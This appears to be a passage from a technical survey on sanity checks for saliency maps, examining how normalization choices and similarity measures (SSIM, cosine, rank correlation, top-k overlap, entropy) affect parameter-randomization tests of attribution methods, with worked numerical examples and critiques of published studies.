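Two common normalizations rescale a map using only its extreme scores. Maximum normalization divides every score by the largest absolute score. Range normalization, also called min-max scaling, subtracts the lowest score and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest, so the scores run from 0 to 1.

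Binder and colleagues object that the maximum is an unstable statistic. For normally distributed scores, it grows without limit as the map gets larger. The largest absolute score in a map of normal noise is typically 3.3 standard deviations at 28 × 28 pixels and 4.3 at 224 × 224, so maximum normalization makes the larger map fainter. The maximum also varies between draws of the noise, by about 6% at 224 × 224, compared with about 0.3% for the root mean square score.

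Binder and colleagues support the objection with a standard result about quantiles. The $p$-th quantile estimated from $n$ scores has a variance of roughly $p(1-p)/(n f^2)$, where $f$ is the probability density at that quantile. (The paper prints $f$ without the square.) Few scores fall near the extremes, so $f$ is tiny there and the variance is large.

This instability affects SSIM and MSE. Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity don't change when a map is divided by a positive number, so the objection applies to the 2018 SSIM results but not to the rank correlations.

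Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) repeat the objection in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, but they describe the 2018 normalization as using the minimum and the maximum. Binder and colleagues describe it as division by the largest absolute score, which leaves zero unchanged. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum can move zero. If a map's scores run from −1 to 3, stretching the range to run from −1 to 1 moves zero to −0.5, so pixels that had no influence appear to count against the class.

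### Second-moment normalization

Binder and colleagues divide each map by the square root of its mean squared score instead. For a map of $H \times W$ pixels,

$$\tilde{A}_{h,w}=\frac{A_{h,w}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h',w'}A_{h',w'}^2}}.$$

Second-moment normalization gives a map a mean squared score of 1. Every pixel contributes to the divisor, so a single extreme score usually has much less effect than under maximum normalization. In the earlier SSIM example, a 299 × 299 noise map has one pixel of 100 standard deviations. Maximum normalization reduces the standard deviation of all the other pixels to 0.01, while second-moment normalization leaves it at about 0.95.

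*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) makes a similar case when it averages maps from several attribution methods. Without normalization, the method with the largest scores dominates the average. Min-max scaling corrects this using only the smallest and largest scores, whereas the alternatives use all of them. One alternative, $l_2$-normalization, is the same as second-moment normalization up to a constant factor.

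The standard deviation is a more familiar divisor than the root mean square, and it also uses every pixel, but it measures distance from the map's mean. Binder and colleagues reject it because the mean has no particular meaning in an attribution map, while zero stands for no contribution to the prediction. Suppose the scores in one map average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and those in another average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A typical score is about 1 away from zero in both maps, but dividing by the standard deviation would make that distance about 10 in the first and 1 in the second.

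The choice of centre also connects MSE with the other measures. If both maps have a mean squared score of 1, expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}=1+1-2\cos(A,B)=2-2\cos(A,B).$$

MSE after second-moment normalization therefore contains the same information as cosine similarity. If the experimenter subtracts each map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, MSE becomes 2 minus twice the Pearson correlation. Choosing whether to subtract the mean before normalizing is thus the same as choosing between Pearson correlation and cosine similarity.

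### Scaling for display

Displaying a saliency map requires scores in a bounded range and colours that people can tell apart, while measurement requires a scale that stays comparable from one network to the next. Binder and colleagues treat these as separate goals and accept division by the maximum for display. Second-moment normalization sets no upper limit on the scores, so Hedström and colleagues call it unsuitable for visualization. Without that limit, the normalization also doesn't determine the data range to use in SSIM.

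Scaling by the maximum causes trouble even for display. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that unless outliers are clipped, everything in the picture can look about equally important. Lucatelli and colleagues scale their weather maps by the largest absolute score but leave out the forecast location. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends scaling by the 99th percentile, computed once for a whole set of maps, because scaling each map by its own maximum gives the strongest pixel in every map the same shade, however weak it is.

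### The cosine of two unrelated maps

Cosine similarity is close to 0 for unrelated maps only if at least one of them has a mean near zero. For example, if two large, non-negative maps are independent and each has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, their cosine similarity is about $m^2/(m^2 + s^2)$.

1. The average of $a_ib_i$ is the product of the two means, $m^2$, because the maps are independent.
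2. The average of $a_i^2$ is $m^2+s^2$, and so is the average of $b_i^2$.
3. Dividing gives
$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}=\frac{1}{1+(s/m)^2}.$$

If the scores typically vary by 20% around their mean, $s/m$ is 0.2 and the cosine is 0.96. More generally, if the maps have Pearson correlation $\rho$, the cosine is

$$\frac{1+\rho\,(s/m)^2}{1+(s/m)^2}.$$

| $s/m$ | Cosine, opposite maps ($\rho=-1$) | Cosine, unrelated maps ($\rho=0$) |
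|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.20 |

With $s/m=0.2$, the cosine stays between 0.92 and 1 however the randomization changes the pattern. The MSE after second-moment normalization has the same problem. It is 2 for unrelated maps with mean zero, but only 0.08 for unrelated maps with $s/m=0.2$.

The formula also helps interpret the mean cosine of 0.357 for the SEAMS masks described earlier. Their mean Pearson correlation was 0.278. If we treat these averages as coming from one pair of masks with equal means and standard deviations, $s/m$ is about 2.9, and two unrelated masks with the same ratio would have a cosine of about 0.11. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests the reported cosine was well above the level for unrelated masks.

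Range normalization can raise the cosine similarity of unrelated signed maps. The maps (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, they become (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), with a cosine of 0.5. The effect is stronger in larger maps, because their lowest score is usually more standard deviations below the mean. After scaling, the ratio of standard deviation to mean, $s/m$, equals the original standard deviation divided by the distance from the original mean down to the lowest score. If that distance is 5 standard deviations in both maps, $s/m$ is 0.2, and the cosine of two unrelated maps rises from about 0 to 0.96, while their Pearson correlation stays at about 0.

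*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes absolute values before scaling its maps to run from 0 to 1, so that arbitrary differences in scale don't affect the comparison of where the scores are. Taking absolute values first keeps zero close to zero, but every map still has a positive mean. As a result, two unrelated maps of normal noise have a cosine similarity of about $2/\pi$, or 0.64, after this procedure. The benchmark doesn't compare its maps by cosine, but anyone who did so in a randomization test after the same procedure would have to allow for this high baseline.

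### One strong pixel

Pearson correlation avoids the problem with the mean, but it gives strong pixels a great deal of weight. Take the maps

$$A=(1,2,3,4,5,30),\qquad B=(5,4,3,2,1,30).$$

The first five pixels are in opposite orders in the two maps. Both maps have a mean of 7.5, so the last pixel is 22.5 above the mean in each, and it contributes 506.25 of the 597.5 total when the paired deviations are multiplied and summed. The squared deviations sum to 617.5 in each map, which gives a Pearson correlation of 0.97. Cosine similarity is 0.98. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so the last pixel counts as rank 6 in both maps. The products of the rank deviations sum to −2.5 and the squares to 17.5, which gives −0.14.

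The effect doesn't disappear in larger maps if the pixel's value is large enough. Two unrelated noise maps of 10,000 pixels have a Pearson correlation of about 0.5 if both have a value of 100 standard deviations at the same pixel. If two maps are otherwise identical, such an outlier in only one of them lowers their Pearson correlation from 1 to about 0.7. Spearman correlation hardly changes in either case.

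Which behaviour is better depends on what the pixel represents. If a viewer would see one bright spot in both pictures, a high Pearson correlation describes them well, but it gives almost no information about the rest of the map.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compares rank and Pearson correlation on the same randomized networks. When the researchers randomized HiT's final linear layer, the rank correlation dropped more steeply than the Pearson correlation. Both fell below 0.5, then levelled off as more layers became random. The paper takes these values as evidence that the map changes a great deal.

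A few strong patches shared by the two maps would produce this gap, as in the six-pixel example. The gap could also arise because the two curves treat sign differently.

The order of operations also matters for HiT because the method spreads the network's bias terms, which belong to no particular patch, evenly across the patches. This adds the same constant to every patch's score. The constant doesn't affect either correlation on signed maps, but it can change the ranking of absolute values. For example, scores of −2 and 1 have absolute values of 2 and 1, but adding 1 to both scores first changes the absolute values to 1 and 2.

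### Top-k overlap

People often look only at the brightest part of a heat map, and top-$k$ overlap compares only that part. It is the number of pixels that are among the $k$ highest-scoring in both maps, divided by $k$. The overlap is 1 if the two sets are the same and averages $k/n$ for two unrelated rankings of $n$ pixels, so a top-10% overlap of 0.10 is chance level.

Rescaling or shifting a map does not change the overlap between top sets. Neither does reordering values within a top set or changing values outside it, as long as the set stays the same. On a signed map, the top set contains the strongest evidence for the class and leaves out strong evidence against it. To include both, the experimenter has to rank the absolute values.

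The choice of $k$ can decide the result. For the six-pixel maps above:

| $k$ | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The maps look identical at $k=1$ and less alike than expected by chance at $k=3$. Ties also need care. If 95% of the pixels score zero, half of a top-10% set is arbitrarily chosen zeros, and code that picks them in pixel order may pick many of the same ones in both maps.

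### Four measures on the same medical images

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) reports cosine similarity, rank correlation and top-10% overlap for the same randomized networks. The paper introduces a small vision transformer for medical images that produces its own attribution map, with one score for each of 196 patches. For the randomization test, Angelakis compared trained and fully randomized networks on 28 images, four from each of seven datasets.

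The comparison also includes RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, and Attention Rollout, which traces the attention weights back through the layers. The last measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the two maps as probability distributions and is 0 when the distributions are identical.

| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
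|---|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| IG | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| GradCAM, adapted | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

Measured by cosine, the network's own map barely changes, but its top patches before and after randomization overlap about as much as chance would predict, and the rank correlation is slightly negative. The cosine is high because the network builds the map with a softmax, which turns the evidence for each patch into a positive number. Two unrelated maps with $s/m$ of about 0.2 would also have a cosine of 0.963. Angelakis concludes that cosine is unreliable on its own for smooth, non-negative maps.

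The cosine similarities between these maps fall in a narrow range, as a comparison in the same paper shows. Angelakis converted the trained networks to 8-bit arithmetic, which changed only 240 of 964,920 predictions. Over 3,600 pairs of maps from before and after the conversion, the mean cosine was 0.99996 and the mean top-10% overlap was 0.969. Comparing the trained network with a random one instead of its nearly identical 8-bit version lowers the cosine by less than 0.04, but the overlap by 0.86.

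Angelakis calls IG the most clearly sensitive method under all four measures, but the table doesn't support this. IG changes most by cosine and by Jensen–Shannon divergence. By top-10% overlap it changes less than every other method except Attention Rollout, and four methods have lower rank correlations. IG therefore ranks as more sensitive than RISE by cosine but less sensitive by overlap.

The IG overlap of 0.225 is more than twice the chance level of 0.10. If the maps were unrelated and their 196 patches independent, an average over 28 images would typically fall within about 0.01 of chance. The real spread is wider because neighbouring patches are rarely independent and the images share networks, but it is probably not wide enough to explain 0.225. IG's input multiplier may explain the excess.

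In the paper, lower rank correlations count as stronger sensitivity. But the −0.163 for the network's own map, like the earlier Grad-CAM++ result, may indicate a weak inverse relationship between the two rankings. RISE is harder to interpret because its cosine similarity of 0.999 suggests maps that are almost flat, in which tiny differences determine the ranking. Some of those differences come from the method's random choice of masks, so the ranking could change considerably even if the network stayed the same.

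## Why noise lowers similarity scores, and two proposed remedies

Some attribution methods produce noisy maps, as RISE does because it uses random masks. Two noisy maps tend to differ whether or not the network has been randomized. Binder and colleagues (CVPR 2023) argue that randomization tests in general favour methods with noisy maps, because a map of pure noise gets the best possible score on the usual similarity measures even though it explains nothing.

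For example, an edge detector ignores the network, so its maps before and after randomization are identical and have a Pearson correlation of 1. If we add independent noise to each map, with nine times the variance of the edge map, the correlation drops to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The method now seems to pass the randomization test, even though it still doesn't depend on anything the network has learned.

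### The theorem for SSIM

In each window, SSIM multiplies a term for the means by a term for the variances and covariance. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the expected means of two maps in a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ their variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ their expected covariance. Binder and colleagues hold the means fixed and assume that the covariance isn't negative. Their theorem states that the expected absolute SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and that this smallest value is at most

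$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. Only the second term of SSIM contains the covariance. Its numerator is $C_2+2\sigma_{AB}$, which is smallest at $\sigma_{AB}=0$ if the covariance can't be negative. The second term then equals the bound above.
2. The mean term is never larger than 1 in absolute value, because $2|\mu_A\mu_B|\le\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$.
3. The product of the two terms is therefore at most the bound.

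The proof also requires fixed variances, although only fixed means appear in the theorem. With a data range of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in both maps, the bound is 0.02, so two unrelated noise maps get nearly the lowest score possible.

### Ranks and squared errors

Spearman correlation is the covariance of the ranks divided by a positive number. If that covariance can't be negative, the lowest possible correlation is 0, which is the average for unrelated noise.

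For MSE, a large value means that the maps disagree. After second-moment normalization, it equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. In terms of the means and covariance of the normalized maps, that is

$$\mathrm{E}[(A-B)^2]=2-2\,\mathrm{E}[AB]=2-2\sigma_{AB}-2\mu_A\mu_B.$$

If the covariance is non-negative, the MSE is largest at $\sigma_{AB}=0$. If either mean is also close to zero, this maximum is about 2. Binder and colleagues measured an MSE close to 2 for the gradient and IG, and took this as a possible sign of noise.

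That inference is weaker than it looks, because random output weights alone produce an average error of 2 for any signed map that changes sign with the logit. In the earlier network whose gradient × input map is always the photograph or its negative, the normalized error is 0 for half of the random draws and 4 for the other half, so it averages 2 even though the maps contain no noise. An error close to 2 in every draw would be better evidence that the maps are unrelated.

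### Where the assumptions fail

If the covariance can be negative, pure noise no longer gets the best score. As in the earlier SSIM examples, a zero-mean patch can score −0.69 against its own negative, well below unrelated noise. Taking the absolute value of SSIM doesn't make noise best either, because the minimum is at a covariance of $-C_2/2$, where the second term is zero. MSE can rise to 4 instead of 2.

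Negative similarities occur in published tests. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which presents a mask-based method for explaining how models represent images, shuffles a network's weights from the top down and reports a Spearman correlation after each of nine stages. Six of the nine correlations are negative, the lowest at −0.24. Most of these values are small enough to be scatter around zero. The strongly negative average for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 is harder to explain that way.

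Binder and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that noise still gets a very small absolute SSIM, even if some other map could do better. This weaker claim is enough for their criticism, but it holds only when the bound is small.

The bound is not small for faint or smooth maps, as the earlier SSIM examples show. Second-moment normalization solves this for maps that are equally noisy everywhere, since the variance is then about 1 and the bound about 0.002. But suppose 1% of the pixels have scores of about 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean squared score is still about 1, but most windows remain faint, so unrelated noise gets a high SSIM there.

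The proof also has a gap, because it puts expected values into the SSIM formula, which is not the same as taking the expected value of SSIM. In the example of the photograph and its negative, the covariance is positive in half of the draws and negative in the rest, so the expected covariance is zero. For a window with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both maps, the theorem gives a bound of 0.15, but the actual SSIM averages 0.85 if the photograph has a mean of 0.5 in that window. The theorem is reliable only if the window's statistics hardly vary between draws, as with independent noise in a large window.

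A remark in the supplement of the paper is wrong as a general statement. Binder and colleagues write that the covariance of the ranks is non-negative exactly when the ordinary covariance is, which would extend the Spearman theorem to any pair of maps with non-negative covariance. This is true of jointly normal scores but not of maps with outliers. The six-pixel maps in the section on normalization have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation of −0.14. The remark also fails in the other direction, for example with

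$$A=(1,2,3,4,5,30),\qquad B=(2,3,4,5,6,1).$$

Five of the six pixels rise together in $A$ and $B$, so the rank correlation is positive (0.14). But the strongest pixel in $A$ is the weakest in $B$, and the products of the paired deviations from the means sum to −57.5, so the ordinary covariance is negative. The rank covariance and the ordinary covariance can also diverge when many scores are close to zero, as in the weather maps of Lucatelli and colleagues. The Spearman theorem is unaffected, because its assumption concerns the ranks.

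### Is a noisy gradient really noise?

Binder and colleagues use the theorems to explain why gradient-based methods do so well in randomization tests. Earlier research found that gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically between nearby inputs that their statistics resemble those of noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. Gradient × input contains this noise, and IG and SmoothGrad contain less of it because they average many gradients.

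The comparison with random noise is limited because computing the gradient twice for the same network and image gives the same map, whereas a random map would differ each time. The fine grain of a gradient map comes from the weights, so its disappearance after randomization is a real effect of the weights. In contrast, the maps from an edge detector with added noise would differ even if the network stayed the same.

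However, a method can do well in the test because its maps are grainy, whether or not the grain is useful to a reader. Binder and colleagues conclude that a similarity score can't separate the effect of randomization from the amount of noise in the maps. They would use it only to check whether randomization has any effect, not to rank methods. They also warn that tuning an attribution method to do well in the test may select a noisier version.

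### Randomization and occlusion give different rankings

Binder and colleagues tried to explain a conflict between two experiments. They tested attribution methods on three image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and averaged the results over the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

One experiment used cascading randomization and measured similarity with SSIM after second-moment normalization. The gradient, gradient × input and IG did best, and Guided Backpropagation did poorly, much as they had in the 2018 results.

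The other experiment changed the image instead of the network. The researchers found the 30 regions of each photograph with the highest average attribution, replaced them one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy, and recorded the probability that the network gave to the class. If a map highlights the regions the network relies on, the probability should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the three gradient-based methods, for regions both 8 and 15 pixels wide.

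A map of pure noise does very well in the randomization test but would do poorly in the occlusion test, where its selection of regions to blur would be random. Moderate noise matters less in the occlusion test, because averaging over a region of 15 × 15 pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of 15. Binder and colleagues attribute the rest of the conflict between the two tests to the parts of the network's behaviour that survive randomization.

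They also acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect criterion, because a partly blurred photograph is not a natural image and altering the regions differently would give different results. They defend it on the grounds that occlusion tests a property of the trained network, whereas a randomization test examines a network that nobody would use.

Blurring removes edges and texture but keeps the average colour, so it disrupts the image less than pasting in random patches does. It may also favour methods that mark edges, such as Guided Backpropagation, whose maps look a lot like the output of an edge detector. An edge detector would therefore have been a useful control, but the comparison includes only attribution methods. The good result for Guided Backpropagation is evidence that its maps mark places that matter to the network, but not that the learned weights determine those places, since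 a network may rely on edges that any edge detector would find.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Hedström and colleagues propose two changes to the randomization test, both of which are meant to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), averages out the noise before comparing the maps. The experimenter makes $N$ copies of the image, adds random noise $\eta_i$ to each, and computes the similarity of the averaged maps:

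$$s\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E_f(x+\eta_i),\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E_{f'}(x+\eta_i)\right).$$

This applies the idea of SmoothGrad to every attribution method. In the example of the edge detector with added noise, averaging 50 maps divides the noise variance by 50. If the input noise hardly changes the edges, the correlation then rises from 0.1 to 1/(1 + 9/50), or about 0.85, and the method no longer appears to pass the randomization test.

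Hedström and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with seven methods, using SSIM. SSIM scores rose strongly for the gradient and SmoothGrad but hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z+, a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. With 50 copies, the largest gap between two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

These results support the claim that noise lowers SSIM, mainly for gradient-based methods. But averaging removed only about a tenth of the gap on each network. Averaging more copies would probably not help much, because the results changed little between 50 and 300 copies. Either most of the gap has other causes, or much of the gradient's irregularity remains after this kind of averaging. Gradients at nearby inputs are not independent, so their noise may not cancel as it does for the edge detector.

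The researchers list several drawbacks. The test needs at least 50 maps for each map in the original version, and someone has to choose the strength of the added noise. The paper gives the noise's standard deviation as 0.2 divided by the range of the input. This looks like a slip, because the SmoothGrad rule it cites defines the noise level as the standard deviation divided by the range, so the standard deviation would be 0.2 times the range. SmoothGrad already averages over noisy inputs, so the change also blurs the distinction between it and the plain gradient. Finally, noise may be a genuine property of a method. Someone who debugs a network with single gradient maps sees that noise, and a score for averaged maps doesn't describe the maps they use.

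The order of randomization affects these figures too. Hedström and colleagues randomized the networks from the input layer up, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. In a separate comparison of the two orders, classification accuracy fell to chance level after the first randomized layer in both. But SSIM tended to fall faster when randomization started at the input layer, and the methods differed less from one another. Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z+ seemed almost unaffected when randomization started at the output layer, but changed more clearly when it started at the input layer. The gaps of 0.38 and 0.50 are therefore not directly comparable with results from randomizing the output layer first.

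### Entropy instead of similarity

The second proposal, Efficient MPRT, measures how complex each map is and checks whether complexity rises when all the weights are random, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. Hedström and colleagues expect a trained network to produce focused maps and a random network to produce maps with less information, and hence higher entropy.

To compute the entropy $\xi$ of a map, sort its scores into $B$ bins and let $p_i$ be the fraction of scores in bin $i$. Then

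$$\xi(A)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i,\qquad q=\frac{\xi(A')-\xi(A)}{\xi(A)},$$

where $A$ is the map for the trained network, $A'$ the map for the fully randomized one, and $q$ the result of the test. A positive $q$ means that entropy rose, which counts in the method's favour. The researchers use 100 bins, so the entropy lies between 0, when all scores fall into one bin, and $\log 100$, or about 4.6, when they are spread evenly.

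The researchers applied the test to ten attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best across these tasks. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. Every map changed to some degree, so all the methods pass a yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the weights, but the researchers judge that they all score poorly in absolute terms.

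Hedström and colleagues also included random attributions as a control, which ranked lower under the entropy test than under the original one, as they should. This is because two maps of noise from the same distribution have nearly the same entropy, so $q$ is about 0, whereas a similarity measure gives the pair an excellent score. Still, LRP-ε, GradCAM and SmoothGrad ranked below random attributions in some settings, by small margins.

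The entropy test has a serious weakness, which is that it ignores where the scores are. Take

$$A=(0,0,0,0,1,2,3,4),\qquad A'=(4,3,2,1,0,0,0,0).$$

The high scores have moved from the right half of the map to the left. Half of the scores are 0 and the others each make up an eighth, so with a separate bin for each value, both maps have an entropy of 1.39 and $q$ is exactly 0. The table compares this with other possible changes:

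| Map after randomization | Spearman correlation with the original | Entropy result $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| The rearranged map $A'$ | −0.86 | 0 |
| Every sign reversed | −1 | 0 |
| Original and new map are unrelated noise | about 0 | about 0 |
| Constant | undefined | −1 |

A result of 0 can therefore mean that the explanation has not changed or that it has changed completely. This can penalize a method that describes the network correctly. In a linear model, for example, the gradient map equals the weights. If the trained weights are normally distributed and the experimenter replaces them with normal random numbers, the map changes everywhere but its entropy stays about the same.

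Constant maps also cause a problem in practice. LIME and KernelSHAP gave constant maps for the fully randomized ResNet-50. Because a constant map has zero entropy, both methods would score −1, the lowest possible value, even though they correctly showed that no superpixel mattered.

The starting entropy limits how high $q$ can go. A map with a starting entropy of 4 can't exceed a $q$ of 0.15, while one that starts at 2 can reach 1.30. Hedström and colleagues consider it an advantage to measure each method relative to its own starting point, because this makes methods easier to compare. But it also lets methods with concentrated maps reach a higher $q$.

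They also say that the histogram normalizes the scores implicitly. If the bins have equal width and run from the lowest score to the highest, as in most software, this normalization has the same weakness as min-max scaling. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an entropy of about 4.6. If one pixel instead has a score of 100, all the others fall into the first bin and the entropy drops to almost 0.

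### How reliable the three versions are

Hedström and colleagues compared the two new tests with the original using MetaQuantus, a procedure for assessing evaluation metrics. It disturbs the image or the network's weights, either slightly or severely. A reliable metric should give similar scores and the same ranking of methods after a slight disturbance, and clearly different results after a severe one. MetaQuantus summarizes the metric's performance as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal.

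They ran this for four combinations of network and dataset and four sets of attribution methods. The table gives the average over the four sets:

| Network and dataset | Original | Averaged inputs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| LeNet, Fashion MNIST | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the 16 comparisons, the entropy test came first nine times, the averaged test seven times, and the original never. Many of the margins are tiny. On VGG-16, for example, the three tests give 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650 for one set of methods. On ImageNet the averages for the three tests differ by no more than 0.02, and the researchers say some of the differences are not statistically significant. The entropy test's clear advantage is on MNIST.

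Reliability in this sense doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. A metric could respond consistently to disturbances and still fail to detect that a map has been rearranged.

### Later use

The entropy test needs only two maps per image, and Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) chose it in *REPEAT* because the original test takes too much computing time. REPEAT shows which pixels matter to a network's internal representation of an image and how certain that importance is. The researchers applied the entropy test to the uncertainty maps instead of the importance maps. With a ResNet-50 on photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, REPEAT scored 0.48, while the gradient scored −0.16, Guided Backpropagation −0.23 and IG −0.17. With a vision transformer, REPEAT's lead was smaller, at 0.13 against −0.10 or lower for the other three.

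The difference may partly reflect how the methods calculate uncertainty. REPEAT estimates the probability $p$ that a pixel is important and uses $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero for every pixel whose status is clear. A trained network can therefore give a map with low entropy, which can rise a lot when the weights are randomized. For the other three methods, the researchers used the standard deviation across ten copies of the image with random parts removed. The entropy test doesn't show how much of REPEAT's advantage comes from the learned weights and how much from the formula.

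Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, adopted the entropy test for satellite and aerial images. They examined ten evaluation metrics and judged randomization and robustness metrics more stable than the others. They consider randomization metrics suitable for these images because the metrics isolate the influence of the learned weights and depend little on the data's characteristics.

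Hedström and colleagues are more cautious, warning that the entropy result may depend on the task or on the size of the objects in the images. Klotz and colleagues themselves consider complexity metrics unreliable for classes that cover a large area, such as forest. The entropy test uses two complexity values from the same image, one for the trained network's map and one for the random network's. Some of the distortion may therefore cancel, but only if the size of the area affects both maps in the same way.

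## What a similarity score must be compared with

We need baselines to judge whether an attribution method passes when the maps of a trained and a randomized network have a similarity of 0.4. If unrelated maps score 0, then 0.4 looks like a failure. If two random networks also score 0.4 on the same image, the trained and randomized networks' maps share only what untrained networks would also produce. If the method uses random masks and two runs on the trained network agree only at 0.45, randomizing the weights has changed almost nothing.

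### Possible references

Four kinds of comparison can supply a reference score:

- Random masks show how high the measure scores when two maps have nothing in common.
- Two independently randomized networks, given the same input, share the image, the architecture and the attribution method, but no weights.
- The input itself, treated as if it were an attribution map, shows how much of a map is a copy of the image.
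- Repeated runs on one trained network, or maps from copies retrained from different starting weights, show how high the score can realistically get. This is an upper reference.

The upper reference matters most for methods with random masks. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* measures how much its maps differ when only the masks change. The standard deviation per pixel is 0.14 with 100 masks, 0.06 with 500 and 0.03 with 2,000. The paper's randomization test uses 1,000 masks, which should give a standard deviation of about 0.04. But without a correlation between repeated runs, we don't know how close to 1 an unchanged network would score.

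With that correlation, an experimenter can correct for the noise. Let $\rho$ be the Pearson correlation between the trained and randomized maps, $q_T$ the correlation between two runs on the trained network, and $q_R$ the correlation between two runs on the same randomized network. The usual statistical correction is

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{q_T\,q_R}}.$$

In the earlier example of an edge detector with added noise, all three correlations are 0.1, so the corrected value is 1 and the method fails, as it should. The correction doesn't change the plain gradient's score, because the plain gradient gives the same map every time.

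IG is deterministic, but its integral is an approximation. Lucatelli and colleagues check the approximation on the trained network by doubling the number of integration steps and correlating the two maps. Their maps stabilize after four steps, and with 64 steps the scores account for 99.99% of the change in the forecast in their main example. A randomization test also needs this check on the random networks, because their numerical error may be much larger, as the infidelity scores of Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest.

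The similarity between maps from retrained copies of a network is a more demanding reference. If two equally accurate copies give maps that are no more alike than the maps from a trained and a random network, a low score after randomization is poor evidence that the map shows what training usually teaches a network.

### The 2018 calibration

Adebayo and colleagues used random masks as their reference. They compared maps for 50 ImageNet images with random masks, and random masks with each other:

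| Comparison | Spearman, signed | Spearman, absolute | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Gaussian mask | −0.0005 | 0.0003 | −0.0016 | 0.0003 |
| IG and Gaussian mask | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0048 | 0.0002 |
| Gradient × input and Gaussian mask | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | −0.0024 | 0.0002 |
| Two Gaussian masks | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| Two uniform masks | 0.0002 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.0008 |

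For the gradient, all four averages are within 0.002 of zero. The only sizeable value is the HOG similarity of 0.078 between two uniform masks, which the type of noise can explain. Uniform scores have a fixed maximum and minimum, so the steepest slopes occur where the horizontal and vertical differences are both large, along the diagonals. Every uniform mask therefore has slightly fuller diagonal bins, whereas Gaussian noise has no preferred direction. With 16 × 16 cells and nine bins, the fuller diagonal bins alone give a correlation of about 0.07.

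The calibration shows that a similarity of 0.4 is not an artifact of the measure, but it doesn't show whether the similarity comes from the image, the architecture or the saliency method's failure to respond to the weights. The input multiplier puts the photograph into both maps, and convolutional filters can trace outlines even with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an untrained network's architecture already affects how it processes images. Earlier research had found that a randomly initialized network, fitted to a single image, can remove noise from it or fill in missing parts.

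Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, treat the randomization test as a causal comparison. They want to measure how the choice of model affects the map, so anything else that makes two maps similar or different is a confounder. On tasks they designed with such confounders in mind, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient, so its usual failure may depend partly on the task.

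Judging by eye has the same problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that SmoothGrad passes, although its map for a random network looks like the output of a noisy edge detector. For gradient × input, the textbook notes that the bird's outline stays visible and the changes are not so large. Maps from a second random network would show how much of each outline appears without training.

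### Random networks as a reference

The similarity between saliency maps from two random networks given the same image is a better reference than noise, but it can also mislead. An edge detector's output does not depend on the network, so its score is 1 both between a trained and a random network and between two random networks. A rule that passes any method whose score is close to this reference would pass the edge detector.

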